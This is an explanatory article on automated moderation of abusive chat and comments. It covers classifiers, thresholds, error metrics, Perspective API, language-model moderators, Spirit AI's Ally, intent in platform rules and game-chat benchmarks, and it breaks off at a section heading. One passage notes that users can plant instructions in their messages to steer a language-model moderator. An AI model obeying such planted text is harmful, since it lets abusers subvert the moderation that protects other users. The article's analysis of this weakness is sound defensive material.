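# Detecting abusive intent in online communities: automated flags, user warnings and escalation to human moderators

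## From a chat message to a warning or a human review

Automated abuse moderation uses software to find and respond to insults, threats and harassment in what people write online. Game companies run this software on text chat, while news sites and social networks run it on comments and posts. Its core is a classifier, a program that assigns each message to a category such as abusive or not abusive. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major social media platforms. People mostly review edge cases and appeals, or label examples to train the next classifier.

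Somebody has to write the rules that the software enforces, and many game companies have not done so in a form that players can easily find. For *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for a standalone code of conduct for each of the 9,586 multiplayer games on Steam, the largest marketplace for PC games, and found one for 350. The true number is probably higher, because they counted only English documents on official sites, and some companies put rules of behaviour in their terms of service. Under these codes, players report misconduct, moderators decide what to do, the company oversees the outcome, and the most serious cases go to the police. The usual consequences are warnings, mutes, suspensions and bans. Automated detection adds cases to those that players report.

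### One message through the system

In the chat of a team shooter, "you're dead next round" is a boast about the game when one friend sends it to another, but when it comes from a stranger who has followed the same player through several matches, it may be a threat, or at least part of a harassment campaign.

The text goes into the classifier, often with some context. ToxBuster, a classifier that the game publisher Ubisoft runs on live chat, takes in earlier lines along with the new one, up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Unified Game Moderation*, Yang, Tullo and Rabbany (2025) added a marker for the game each line comes from, so that one model could work across several games. Researchers at the University of Southern California found that context improved a model's moderation of live-stream chat by 35%, according to USC Viterbi's *Cooling Down the Hot Takes on Twitch* (2023).

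The classifier gives each message a score, usually from 0 to 1, with higher scores for messages that are more likely to be abusive. Many systems also produce an intent label, which describes the message's purpose, such as insult, threat or banter. The software infers this label from text without knowing what the sender intended, and even people disagree about what such messages mean. For example, Ubisoft's categories separate life-threatening threats from other threats, but a line about dying in the next round of a shooter could plausibly fit either category or neither.

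Suppose the score is 0.74 and the label is "threat". The system treats the message as abusive if the score is at or above its flag threshold. Thresholds differ between operators, often for no documented reason. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that many researchers who used Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, chose cut-offs such as 0.7 ad hoc. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to comment software for news sites, gives 0.8 as the default. The system would flag this message with a threshold of 0.7 but not with 0.8.

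If the message scores over the threshold, the system checks the sender's record. A first flag in a year may only be logged, while a tenth in a week may take the sender past the persistence threshold, the number of flags within a set period at which the system warns or penalises a user. A warning is a notice after an offence that further offences will bring a penalty. The penalty, such as a day without chat, is commonly one step on a penalty ladder that ends in a permanent ban. The system may instead escalate the case to a human moderator, typically because the score falls in the review band, a middle range too uncertain for automatic action.

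Few real systems have every one of these parts. In Coral, when a comment scores above the threshold, the commenter sees a prompt to reconsider it before posting and can edit the text. If the revised comment scores low enough, it appears as normal. If it still scores too high, it stays off the page and goes to a moderator, who sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment. Coral has no step for checking the commenter's history. Ubisoft's system, by contrast, produces a list of players. Yang and colleagues report that it identifies an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour merits a sanction.

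### How to count the errors

A system of this kind can flag an acceptable message (a false positive) or miss an abusive one (a false negative). Flagging "you're dead next round" would be a false positive if it was a joke between friends, but if a stalker sent it and its score of 0.5 was too low to be flagged, that would be a false negative. The table shows an invented batch of 100 messages.

| | Abusive | Acceptable | Total |
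|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are abusive, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of all abusive messages that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.73 for this batch. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the system sorts correctly, is a poor guide because a program that never flagged anything would reach 90%, compared with 94% for the system in the table.

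The base rate is the share of all messages in a community that are abusive. In the table it is 10%, and precision depends heavily on it. Imagine 10,000 messages of which only 100 are abusive, and leave the classifier exactly as it was, so that it catches eight in ten abusive messages and wrongly flags 4 in every 90 acceptable ones. It now flags 80 abusive messages and 440 acceptable ones, and precision drops to 15%. In general:

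precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + wrong-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

where the wrong-flag rate is the share of acceptable messages that the system flags. This matters for anyone reading test results, because test collections tend to contain far more abuse than live traffic. About 32% of the messages are toxic in a collection of chat from the game Dota 2 that Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, used to compare methods. A precision figure measured there would not carry over to a community where one message in fifty is abusive.

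Raising the flag threshold makes a system flag fewer messages, usually with higher precision and lower recall. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) show a similar trade-off on the social network Bluesky, though between two systems rather than two settings of one. They judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly chosen posts unsafe under Bluesky's rules. Bluesky's own moderation had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, so every post it acted on was unsafe, but it missed nearly nine in ten unsafe posts. The best language model they tried, Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. (The posts included pictures, and "unsafe" covered pornography and gore as well as abuse, so the figures don't measure chat moderation.) The language model had the higher F1 score, 0.60 against 0.22. But if every flag led straight to a suspension, nearly half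 of the suspensions would be mistakes, which few operators would accept. The same model looks much more useful if a flag only sends the post to a moderator.

### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest classifiers are lists of forbidden words. A list containing "dead" will flag both "you're dead next round" and "my mouse is dead", but miss "ur d3ad". Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen describe the method as cheap and brittle, with many false positives and false negatives, because a list can't account for sarcasm, slang or who is talking to whom. Keywords can still strongly affect filters that are supposed to do more than match words. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming site Twitch's chat filter, AutoMod, found that adding slurs to hateful messages raised their removal rate to 100%. AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages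 that used sensitive words to teach or encourage.

To train a classifier, people label many thousands of messages, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. One widely used collection holds 159,571 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with labels for categories such as insult, threat and obscenity. Early classifiers used counts of words and letter sequences. Current ones represent each word by a set of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "dead" before "next round" gets different numbers from "dead" before "battery". Such classifiers are fast. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen put the simpler ones at under 10 milliseconds a message on an ordinary processor. Their weakness is that the definition of abuse is fixed during training. When Ubisoft split its threat category and created a separate one for sexual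 harassment, Yang and colleagues needed examples with the new labels before they could train a model on them.

Perspective is the best-known trained classifier. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and offered it free. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, some from the comment sections of publishers such as *The New York Times*. It returns a score for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive somebody out of the discussion. It covers 18 languages and can also score insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language.

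That definition concerns a comment's effect on readers rather than the writer's purpose, so a high score is weak evidence of intent to harass. Hartmann and colleagues add that the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, even if it seemed unlikely to drive anyone away. Perspective also scores text without its context, so "You're dead next round" gets the same score between old friends as between strangers. A score of 0.74 does not mean that 74% of such messages in a given community are abusive, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, which no real community resembles.

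Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions, which is a problem for anyone using a fixed threshold. Hartmann and colleagues cite one collection of texts in which rescoring with a later version cut the number of toxic items by a net 49%. They also list biases. In early tests the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 where the same insult in English scored 0.97. Their case against Perspective is strong, although they concede that it rests partly on Jigsaw's unusual openness. Closed competitors may be no better, and outsiders have far less material for checking them.

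Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December as its last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Some users have already left. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a contributor says that customers instead sort posts with a language model, which they can adapt to their own community.

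With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the operator supplies the written rules each time the model runs. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the method. The input combines an instruction, the policy and the content. The output is a label, a probability *p* that the content violates the policy, and a written rationale. The system then compares *p* with a threshold, as it would any other score. Because the policy is part of the input, a game company that wants to permit threats against characters can add a sentence saying so, and the new rule applies to the next message without retraining.

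More detailed rules help. In the Bluesky tests, models given only category names and short descriptions flagged far too much. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. But the models used only a small part of these rules. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for supporting passages, one model never cited half of the 177 rules. Bluesky's policy is also short, at about 3,000 words, compared with more than 26,000 for Meta's. A model built for safety screening is not necessarily better than a general one. Llama Guard, which Meta designed to label text as safe or unsafe, reached an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from.

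The evidence is less settled on how much the wording of the rules affects decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor changes in wording or presentation can reverse decisions on identical content. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95 to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same as they varied the amount of detail. But if 2.7% of posts are unsafe, the 4 or 5% of decisions that changed would outnumber all the unsafe posts. Models also disagree with each other about messages like the example, and one model often passed posts as safe that another had labelled rude.

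Neumann and colleagues have a different objection, which is that a platform's rules rank below instructions from the company that built the model. A rule that seems hard is therefore only one layer in a hierarchy the platform doesn't control. Users can also plant instructions for the model in their messages. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, partly because a model cannot be held accountable for a decision when someone appeals it.

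Speed and cost keep the older methods in use. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, took 700 to 1,100 milliseconds per message when reached over the internet. In the Bluesky tests, running Gemini 3.5 on 4,000 posts cost $26 to $49, or about a cent a post. At that price, handling Perspective's peak traffic would cost several million dollars a day, although short chat messages without pictures would cost less. Yang and colleagues therefore still consider small trained models the practical choice for live chat. They used a language model to relabel training data in other languages.

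### Spirit AI's Ally

None of these methods can tell from the words alone whether "you're dead next round" was welcome. In 2017 the startup Spirit AI proposed software that would ask the target. Its product, Ally, described in MIT Technology Review's *An AI Ally to Combat Bullying in Virtual Worlds* (2017), would classify the language and then check whether the two players had interacted before. If they seemed to be strangers, a computer-controlled character would message the target, mention the remark and ask whether they were okay. If the target dismissed it as banter, the system would adjust its rules to leave similar behaviour alone in future. If the target felt abused, the system would approach the offender.

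In *Spirit AI and the promise of automated content moderation*, Cross (2017) describes seeing a demonstration of the Ally bot at that year's Game Developers Conference. One player kept demanding a group invitation from another. Ally asked the target if they were okay, and when the target said no, it put the offender on the target's ignore list and offered further options, including a report to a human moderator. Ally was also meant to treat one player repeatedly telling another to stop as a signal, even if the offender had used no suspicious words or had typed nothing at all.

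Asking the target helps because they know things about the relationship that no classifier can extract from a line of chat. Learning from the target's reaction is harder to defend. If a player shrugs off "you're dead next round" from a friend, that is good evidence about those two people but poor evidence about how a stranger would take it. Spirit AI's developers told Cross that they hoped eventually to fit rules to each player, which would reduce this problem. Cross also worried that determined harassers learn where the line is and stay just inside it.

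In March 2017, most of the design was not in use. Ally was gathering data behind the scenes in three online games, but no bot was talking to players, and any action against an account required a human moderator. In a later GamesIndustry.biz interview, *Using AI to take the "emotional work" out of community management*, Mitu Khandaker of Spirit AI said the company was doing the detection "for now" and leaving intervention to community managers. She also said the company worked to avoid false positives because they make more work for moderators.

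Emily Short, then Spirit AI's chief product officer, gives the clearest account of how Ally worked in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Smarter Than I*. Ally analysed chat and ranked cases for moderators, so a player with fifteen flagged interactions would rise to the top of the list. Depending on the client's settings, it could also alert a moderator or trigger an automatic response such as a mute. The interviewer had gathered from Spirit AI's website that Ally could contact players, but Short said there was no live case of the system driving an interaction with them, and the scene on the website was a mock-up.

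Short and her interviewer disagreed about whom such a system is for, though neither had figures. He thought the players who had ruined his matches knew what they were doing and did not care. Short accepted that soft methods would probably not stop those people and that companies needed a way to exclude them. But she thought a significant part of the problem came from players who do not know a community's norms or have forgotten that they are talking to a person. She thought a warning or a suggestion might influence them.

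Twitch later bought Spirit AI, according to Batchelor's *Twitch updates measures to clamp down on child grooming*. PC Gamer's *Twitch strengthens methods to combat child predators* quotes Twitch's stated purpose, which was to build "more nuanced classifiers" for harmful text. Twitch did not mention a bot that would ask players whether they were all right.

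## What intent means in platform rules, and whether people can read it from text

A rule against abuse can depend on the words in a message, its effect on the target, the sender's purpose, or the kind of act the message performs, such as a threat, an insult, a joke or a quotation. Spirit AI chose to look at effect when it designed Ally to ask players whether a remark had bothered them.

The act a message performs, such as making a threat, is easy to confuse with the sender's purpose. *ToxiREX*, a collection of labelled Reddit comments (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), treats a comment as a threat if it expresses an intention to put a person or group in a bad situation in the future. An annotator can often decide that from the conversation, without knowing whether the sender would ever carry out the threat. The purpose is what the sender wanted, which might have been to frighten someone,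 to make a friend laugh or to win an argument.

On hard cases the four kinds of rule give different answers:

| Case | Words | Purpose | Effect | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends trade insults during a match | Violation | No violation | No violation if both enjoy it | Teasing, so no violation |
| A player quotes a slur that someone called her, to report it | Violation | No violation | Unclear, as bystanders may take offence | Quotation, so no violation |
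| A stranger sends a polite message, the fiftieth that day | No violation | Depends on why he keeps writing | Violation if it distresses the target | No violation in any single message |
| "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again", to a housemate | Violation | No violation if he is only annoyed | Usually no violation | Exaggeration, so no violation |

A program that has only the message to work from can apply only a rule about words, and on the natural reading that rule gives the wrong result in all four cases. A rule about purpose works for three of them but is hard to apply to the fiftieth message, because the stranger may sincerely want to apologise while the target still has to deal with fifty messages. A rule about effect handles that case best, but the outcome then depends on how sensitive the target is, and a target with a grudge can claim distress. A rule about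 acts could also cover the case if it defined the act across messages, for instance as continuing to contact someone who has asked the sender to stop. Software can check that with a message count and a record of the request.

The labels in existing data often mix these things up. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, compared the labels in 18 collections of abusive text and found no agreed definition of abuse. One collection keeps "hate speech" for threats and incitement and puts insults under "offensive language", while others call all of these hate speech. A few handle quotation better. For example, one scheme described in the paper has separate non-abusive categories for slurs used without hate and for speech that answers abuse.

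### Rules about intent, data without it

Platforms often write their rules in terms of purpose. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, argue that this gives automated moderation a job it cannot do reliably. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Under most platform policies and legal definitions, whether a message is abusive depends on somebody's state of mind, usually the speaker's.
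2. Nobody can observe a state of mind directly. People infer it from what others say and do, and from the circumstances.
3. Detection programs work mostly from the words of short messages, and they learn from labels that annotators often chose without knowing the circumstances.
4. So these programs cannot reliably apply the policies, and they need more and different kinds of information.

Wang and colleagues support the claim about policies by quoting several in force in May 2024. Twitter defined hateful entities as those that had "systematically and intentionally" promoted hateful conduct. Instagram said it might allow people to share hate speech to challenge it, but asked them to "express your intent clearly". TikTok's definition covered content that "intends to or does attack" people over attributes such as race. An earlier version of the study, *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic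 Moderation of Social Media Content* (2024), also includes a statement by Meta that context can indicate a person's intent.

These quotations show that intent matters to large platforms, but they are weaker support for a claim about most policies. Twitter's wording concerned entities with a record of promoting hate, which is a narrower matter than one player's insult in a chat. TikTok's wording included an "or", so an attack broke the rule whatever the sender intended.

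The evidence on training data is more systematic. Wang and colleagues found 42 English-language collections of social media text from 2016 to 2024 by searching a database of academic papers, an existing catalogue and citations. In 20 collections, the annotators' instructions or definitions mentioned intent. In 15, the annotators got some context, and in 14 they had to identify the target. Only three collections met all three criteria. The criterion for intent was lenient, because a single use of the word in a definition was enough to count.

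In the full list in the 2024 version, nine of the 42 collections showed annotators some of the surrounding conversation. Another six gave them only facts about the account or the post, such as a location or an attached image. Of the 20 collections that mentioned intent, 12 provided no context, so their annotators had to judge intent from the words alone.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 168 papers on detection programs, published between 2013 and early 2024. They looked for ten kinds of information that might help to show intent, including the earlier conversation, the links between accounts and the platform's own rules. Facts about the user were the most common kind, but only 16 papers used them. Two papers used the platform's rules. Three papers used six of the ten kinds, and none used more. An appendix, *Categorization of features considered by the detection models* (2025), explains that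 a user's history is included because people who abuse others repeatedly may be acting more intentionally, and because some groups accept words that others would find abusive.

This is good evidence about academic research up to early 2024, but weaker evidence about what companies use now. Ubisoft's ToxBuster already uses earlier lines of chat, and an operator can give a language model the thread and the rules together. In a small test of this approach by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5's output for the same statements changed when they added context, while four older classifiers produced inconsistent results and relied heavily on single words.

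The sentence about the dishes comes from their paper. ToxicBERT, a trained classifier, labelled it toxic and threatening. It is an odd example of missing context because most readers would recognise the exaggeration without any context. ToxicBERT misclassified what was already in the text. Friends trading insults are a better example because their words alone could be either friendly or abusive.

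### Outward evidence, harm and prompts

Courts cannot see into minds either, but they regularly decide questions of intent, as Wang and colleagues accept. According to the 2024 version, legal proof of intent often rests on evidence of purpose (a conscious desire to bring something about) or knowledge (awareness of the likely result and indifference to it). A signature, for example, counts as outward evidence that someone intends to enter a contract.

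The privacy of mental states does not rule out rules about intent, but applying them depends on how much evidence the decision-maker has. A moderator with the chat log, the sender's record and the target's request to stop has the sort of evidence a court would use, while a classifier with a single line of text does not. The knowledge standard also helps when someone sends a fiftieth polite message. If the target has told the sender to stop, the sender knows what effect the next message will have, whatever he hopes to achieve. Platforms would still have to decide whose intent counts, because the person who wrote a slur and the person who reposts it as evidence may have opposite purposes.

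Platforms could instead base their rules on harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches do this and say their own work isn't meant to replace them. A harm rule avoids questions about the sender's mind, but the text alone doesn't show harm either. The platform has to ask the target, wait for a report, or guess how a typical reader would react, as Perspective does in its definition of toxicity. Dropping intent also weakens protection for speakers. The 2024 version points out that requiring intent narrows the range of content a platform may remove and makes the remaining removals easier to justify. A sensible compromise would be to hide a message or check on its target based on likely harm, but to require evidence of purpose or knowledge before banning the sender.

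Wang and colleagues also suggest that platforms could gather new evidence of intent by asking users what they mean before they post certain kinds of content. They say the answer would be "potentially reliable evidence", and the question would give users a moment to think. (Experimenters have separately measured whether prompts change what people post.) Expecting reliable answers seems optimistic, because harassers will claim to be joking. What users do after a prompt may be more informative. Someone who reads a notice that a message could hurt its target, and sends it unchanged, at least knew of the risk. But friends who know that a joke is welcome will also send it unchanged, so even this evidence is weak if the classifier often triggers the prompt by mistake.

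### Judging messages with and without the conversation

If the conversation contains evidence of intent, people who see it should label some messages differently. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested this on 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group of paid online workers saw each comment alone, while a separate group also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the researchers rounded their average to a yes or no. The previous comment can change the meaning of a reply such as "Great argument!", which sounds like praise until the reader learns that it answers a comment calling someone "inherently stupid".

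Context changed the labels of 13 comments (5.2%), nine to toxic and four to acceptable. This is weak evidence that context makes comments seem more toxic, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time if both directions were equally likely. In a larger test, workers also labeled more comments toxic with context (151 of 10,000) than without it (59 of 10,000). But the two batches contained different comments, so it is impossible to tell which labels changed.

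Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found a large effect in the opposite direction on Twitter. They had workers label 8,018 tweets with the earlier tweets in the thread, and about three months later had the same pool of workers label them without. The workers labelled 1,472 tweets abusive without context and 800 with it. One user's line about "fucking hanging up now" turned out to be a joke in reply to another user's joke about a phone call. The association between profanity and the abusive label was also weaker with context, at 0.39 compared with 0.77 without it, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one.

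Menini and colleagues also report that workers were less likely to call a tweet abusive if it had a longer thread behind it. With context, they called 6% of tweets abusive if more than five tweets came before, against 12% if only one did. Without context, the figures were 14% and 20%, so part of the difference does not come from reading the thread. The researchers could still retrieve only 38% of the tweets that an earlier project had labelled abusive or hateful, against 55% of the rest. Much of the worst abuse, which context would be least likely to excuse, was therefore probably missing from the sample.

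Results for news comments are similar to those for Twitter. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) had workers label 10,000 comments, each shown with the comment before it, and compared their labels with existing ones from people who had seen the comments alone. With context, the share of workers calling a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. After rounding to yes or no, 94.7% of labels stayed the same. Xenos and colleagues call this consistent with the 2020 study, although that study had found more toxicity with context. Different groups of workers produced the two sets of labels, so context may not explain the whole difference. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) reanalysed the replies in this collection, counting a reply as toxic if at least half of its raters said so.

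| Messages | Context | Abusive or toxic without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and title | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Two batches of 10,000 Wikipedia comments | Previous comment and title | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 8,018 tweets | Earlier tweets in the thread | 18% | 10% |
| 9,903 replies to news comments | Previous comment | 7.2% | 1.2% |

*Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes the Wikipedia and Twitter findings as contrasting, but both may be right. On Twitter, friends swear at each other, and readers can tell from the thread that they are friends. Wikipedia editors probably do this less, so context there mainly helps readers notice sarcasm and hidden insults. Game chat is more like Twitter, so context would probably change more judgments from abusive to harmless than the reverse, though none of these experiments used game chat.

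Context did little to improve the classifiers of the time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving a classifier the previous comment and found no consistent gain. Perspective ranked a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one 79% of the time with the comment alone and 82% with the previous comment attached, a difference too small to rule out chance. The researchers suspected that comments whose meaning depends on context were too rare to affect the average. The follow-up by Xenos and colleagues supports this, since the previous comment clearly reduced Perspective's errors only on comments where it had also changed people's judgements.

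Menini and colleagues' best classifier reached an F1 of 0.83 on abusive tweets without context, and at most 0.57 with it. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) takes this drop as a sign that adding a lot of context can do more harm than good. The experiment can't show that, because the classifier with context also had to match different labels, from workers who had read the thread. A fair test would keep those labels and vary only what the classifier sees. The drop is better evidence that labels are easier to predict when they depend on the presence of swear words.

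Later work found context more useful. *Context Matters* (2025) used features of both a message and its reply, and found that features from the surrounding conversation can greatly improve detection of abusive replies compared with using the reply's text alone.

### Language models with the conversation in front of them

Language models read threads much better than the classifiers of 2020 did, but they still don't judge comments the way people who have read the thread do. Yue compared seven models with human labels on news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic, called 22% of comments toxic, about three times the share that the crowd of human raters did. Much of the excess came from the word "you". Among comments that people had judged acceptable, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, whom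 Yue checked against the other raters, the corresponding rates were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Replies further down a thread address other people more often, so this error makes long arguments look more toxic than they are. With each level of depth, the share of replies that Haiku flagged rose by 1.29 percentage points more than the share that people called toxic. Showing Haiku the comment before each reply did not help, as the difference grew to 1.59 points. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also made the results worse.

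This could be serious for game chat, where players mostly talk to each other and "you're dead next round" is an ordinary sentence. But Yue found no such effect for a single "you" in dialogues between people and chatbots, where most messages address the other party. Only a test on game chat would show which pattern holds there.

Models also miss abuse that depends on the conversation. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes a multi-step language-model system that found 24 of 40 harassing messages, with an F1 of 0.28. These figures imply that fewer than one in five of the messages it flagged were harassment. The 16 it missed tended to be indirect or to make sense only within the conversation.

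Facts about the people involved are another kind of context, but using them is risky. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) told language models who was making a joke to whom and asked whether the speaker's intent was benign or malicious. The models labelled 39.2% of jokes by white speakers to Black listeners malicious, compared with 25.6% in the reverse direction. Some of that gap may be defensible, because a joke can carry different weight depending on who tells it. But a platform that used such judgements would punish users differently for the same words because of their race, and it would have trouble defending that on appeal.

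### How far people agree, and what that does to accuracy figures

Researchers have also asked annotators about intent directly. *Social Bias Frames* (2019) had annotators judge whether posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites were offensive and whether they were intended to offend. The options for intent were intended, probably intended, probably not intended and not intended, according to *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (2023). Pairs of annotators agreed 75% of the time about intent and 76% of the time about offensiveness.

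Raw agreement flatters the judges, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.46 for intent and 0.51 for offensiveness. Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories. Workers agreed 94% of the time on whether a speaker belonged to the group that the post was about, but alpha was 0.17 because only 5% of answers were "yes". This is discouraging for moderation, because whether a remark is a slur or banter often depends on whether the speaker belongs to that group.

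The experiments on context report higher agreement, though their measures differ. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it, so seeing the conversation did not increase agreement. Menini and colleagues report 85.6% raw agreement with context, which they convert to a score of 0.71 by assuming that chance would produce 50% agreement. That assumption favors a high score, because two judges who each called a random tenth of the tweets abusive would agree 82% of the time.

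The annotators in *Social Bias Frames* may have inferred intent from the offensive words, as the workers on Twitter seem to have done until they saw the threads. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that people read intent about as well as they recognise offence, since judges can agree because they share a false impression. Finding out would require asking the senders, which none of these annotation experiments did. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) notes that little research has examined the limits of outsiders' labels for private states, and points to earlier work that compared the sarcasm writers intended with the sarcasm outsiders perceived.

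Disagreement between labellers is also hard to resolve. Native speakers labelled almost 3,000 comments for *ToxiREX*, and Schouten and colleagues found that many of the apparent disagreements reflected different but defensible readings. Taking the majority's answer hides this, and a classifier is then marked wrong for choosing the other reasonable reading.

Errors in human labels limit what an accuracy figure can mean. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are really abusive and that the human labels are wrong for 5% of messages of each kind. The labels then mark 95 of the abusive messages and 45 of the acceptable ones as abusive. A perfect classifier would flag only the 100 abusive messages, but measured against these labels it would have an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 95% and a recall of only 68%. A classifier could reach a higher accuracy only by reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes.

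Labelling mistakes do more damage when they all lean the same way. In the Twitter experiment, workers called 1,472 tweets abusive when they saw them without context. If the labels given with context are correct, at most 800 of those tweets (54%) were abusive. A classifier that reproduced the context-free labels exactly would get a perfect score in an ordinary test, which uses those same labels, but nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

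Yue shows that better agreement with human labels can come with worse bias. Of four prompts for Haiku, the one with eight worked examples produced the labels that best matched the human ones. It raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.25 to 0.27 but also made the false rise in toxicity down the thread steeper. An operator choosing a prompt by agreement score would have picked that one.

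## Benchmark tests of classifiers that label intent

A benchmark is a fixed collection of messages with human labels. Researchers run competing classifiers on it and count how often each one matches the labels. In several benchmarks, classifiers label the intent of a message instead of whether it is abusive, and in some they also label the role of each word in the message.

### How a joint model labels a message and its words

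The method comes from voice assistants. To carry out the request "Call John", an assistant has to identify the intent of the whole sentence (make a call) and the role of the important words ("John" is the person to call). Slot filling is the task of identifying these roles, and a joint model identifies the intent and the roles together.

*CONDA* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021) labels the intent of 44,869 messages from 1,921 matches of Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It uses four intent classes: explicit toxicity (an open insult), implicit toxicity (an insult that readers have to infer, often from earlier messages), action (such as a call to report a player or pause the game) and other. It also labels each word as a toxic word, character name, Dota term, general game slang, pronoun or other.

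The most accurate model they tested, Joint BERT, would handle "you're dead next round" roughly like this:

1. A clean-up step expands the contraction, which gives "you are dead next round".
2. The program puts a marker in front of the five words and turns the marker and each word into numbers that depend on the whole message.
3. One output layer reads the marker's numbers and gives each intent a probability, say 0.60 for other, 0.25 for explicit, 0.10 for implicit and 0.05 for action. The intent label is therefore "other".
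4. Another output layer does the same for each word. "You" should come out as a pronoun, "dead" as a toxic word and the remaining three as other.
5. In training, the program also compares both sets of answers with the correct ones and adds the two errors together. Reducing the total changes the numbers that both layers read, so learning about words can improve the intent label.

A message can contain a toxic word without being toxic. "Dead" is on CONDA's list of toxic words, but it appears 89 times in messages with the intent "other" and only 9 times in implicitly toxic ones. CONDA also has no class for threats, so the closest labels for a stalker's threat would be explicit or implicit toxicity.

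| Intent | Share of messages | Joint BERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit toxicity | 13.3% | 0.87 |
| Implicit toxicity | 6.4% | 0.77 |
| Action | 6.4% | 0.80 |
| Other | 73.9% | 0.95 |

An F1 of 0.77 for implicit toxicity seems surprisingly high, because the models received only the message itself, while the annotators had read the conversation. The word "ez" (easy), which winners type to belittle the losers, probably explains much of the score. The annotators agreed early on that messages with "ez" would generally count as implicit toxicity, and the word occurs 1,932 times in a class of about 2,900 messages. A program can therefore find a large part of the class by searching for that word.

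The word labels were easier still, with an F1 of 0.99. Weld and colleagues had produced them automatically by looking up each word in lists, so the models mostly had to relearn the lists. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *In-game Toxic Language Detection*, describe a later contest on these labels among 312 student teams. The winning program used a table of how often each word had carried each label in the training data. It reached between 98.1% and 99.5% on the individual labels. (The overall F1 of 99.9% that they report can't be right, since an average cannot exceed every score that goes into it.)

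### Macro and weighted averages

With more than two classes, each class gets its own F1. To score the class "threat", a researcher treats threats as the messages to find and everything else as the rest. Suppose a classifier sorts 100 messages and makes only two mistakes, calling both threats insults:

| Class | Messages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
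| Insult | 8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Threat | 2 | no flags | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is 98%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the class scores:

macro F1 = (1.00 + 0.89 + 0.00) ÷ 3 = 0.63

The two threats count for as much as the 90 harmless messages. Weighted F1 instead multiplies each class's score by that class's share of the messages. That gives 0.97 here and almost completely hides that the classifier never finds a threat.

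### What ToxBuster gains from earlier chat

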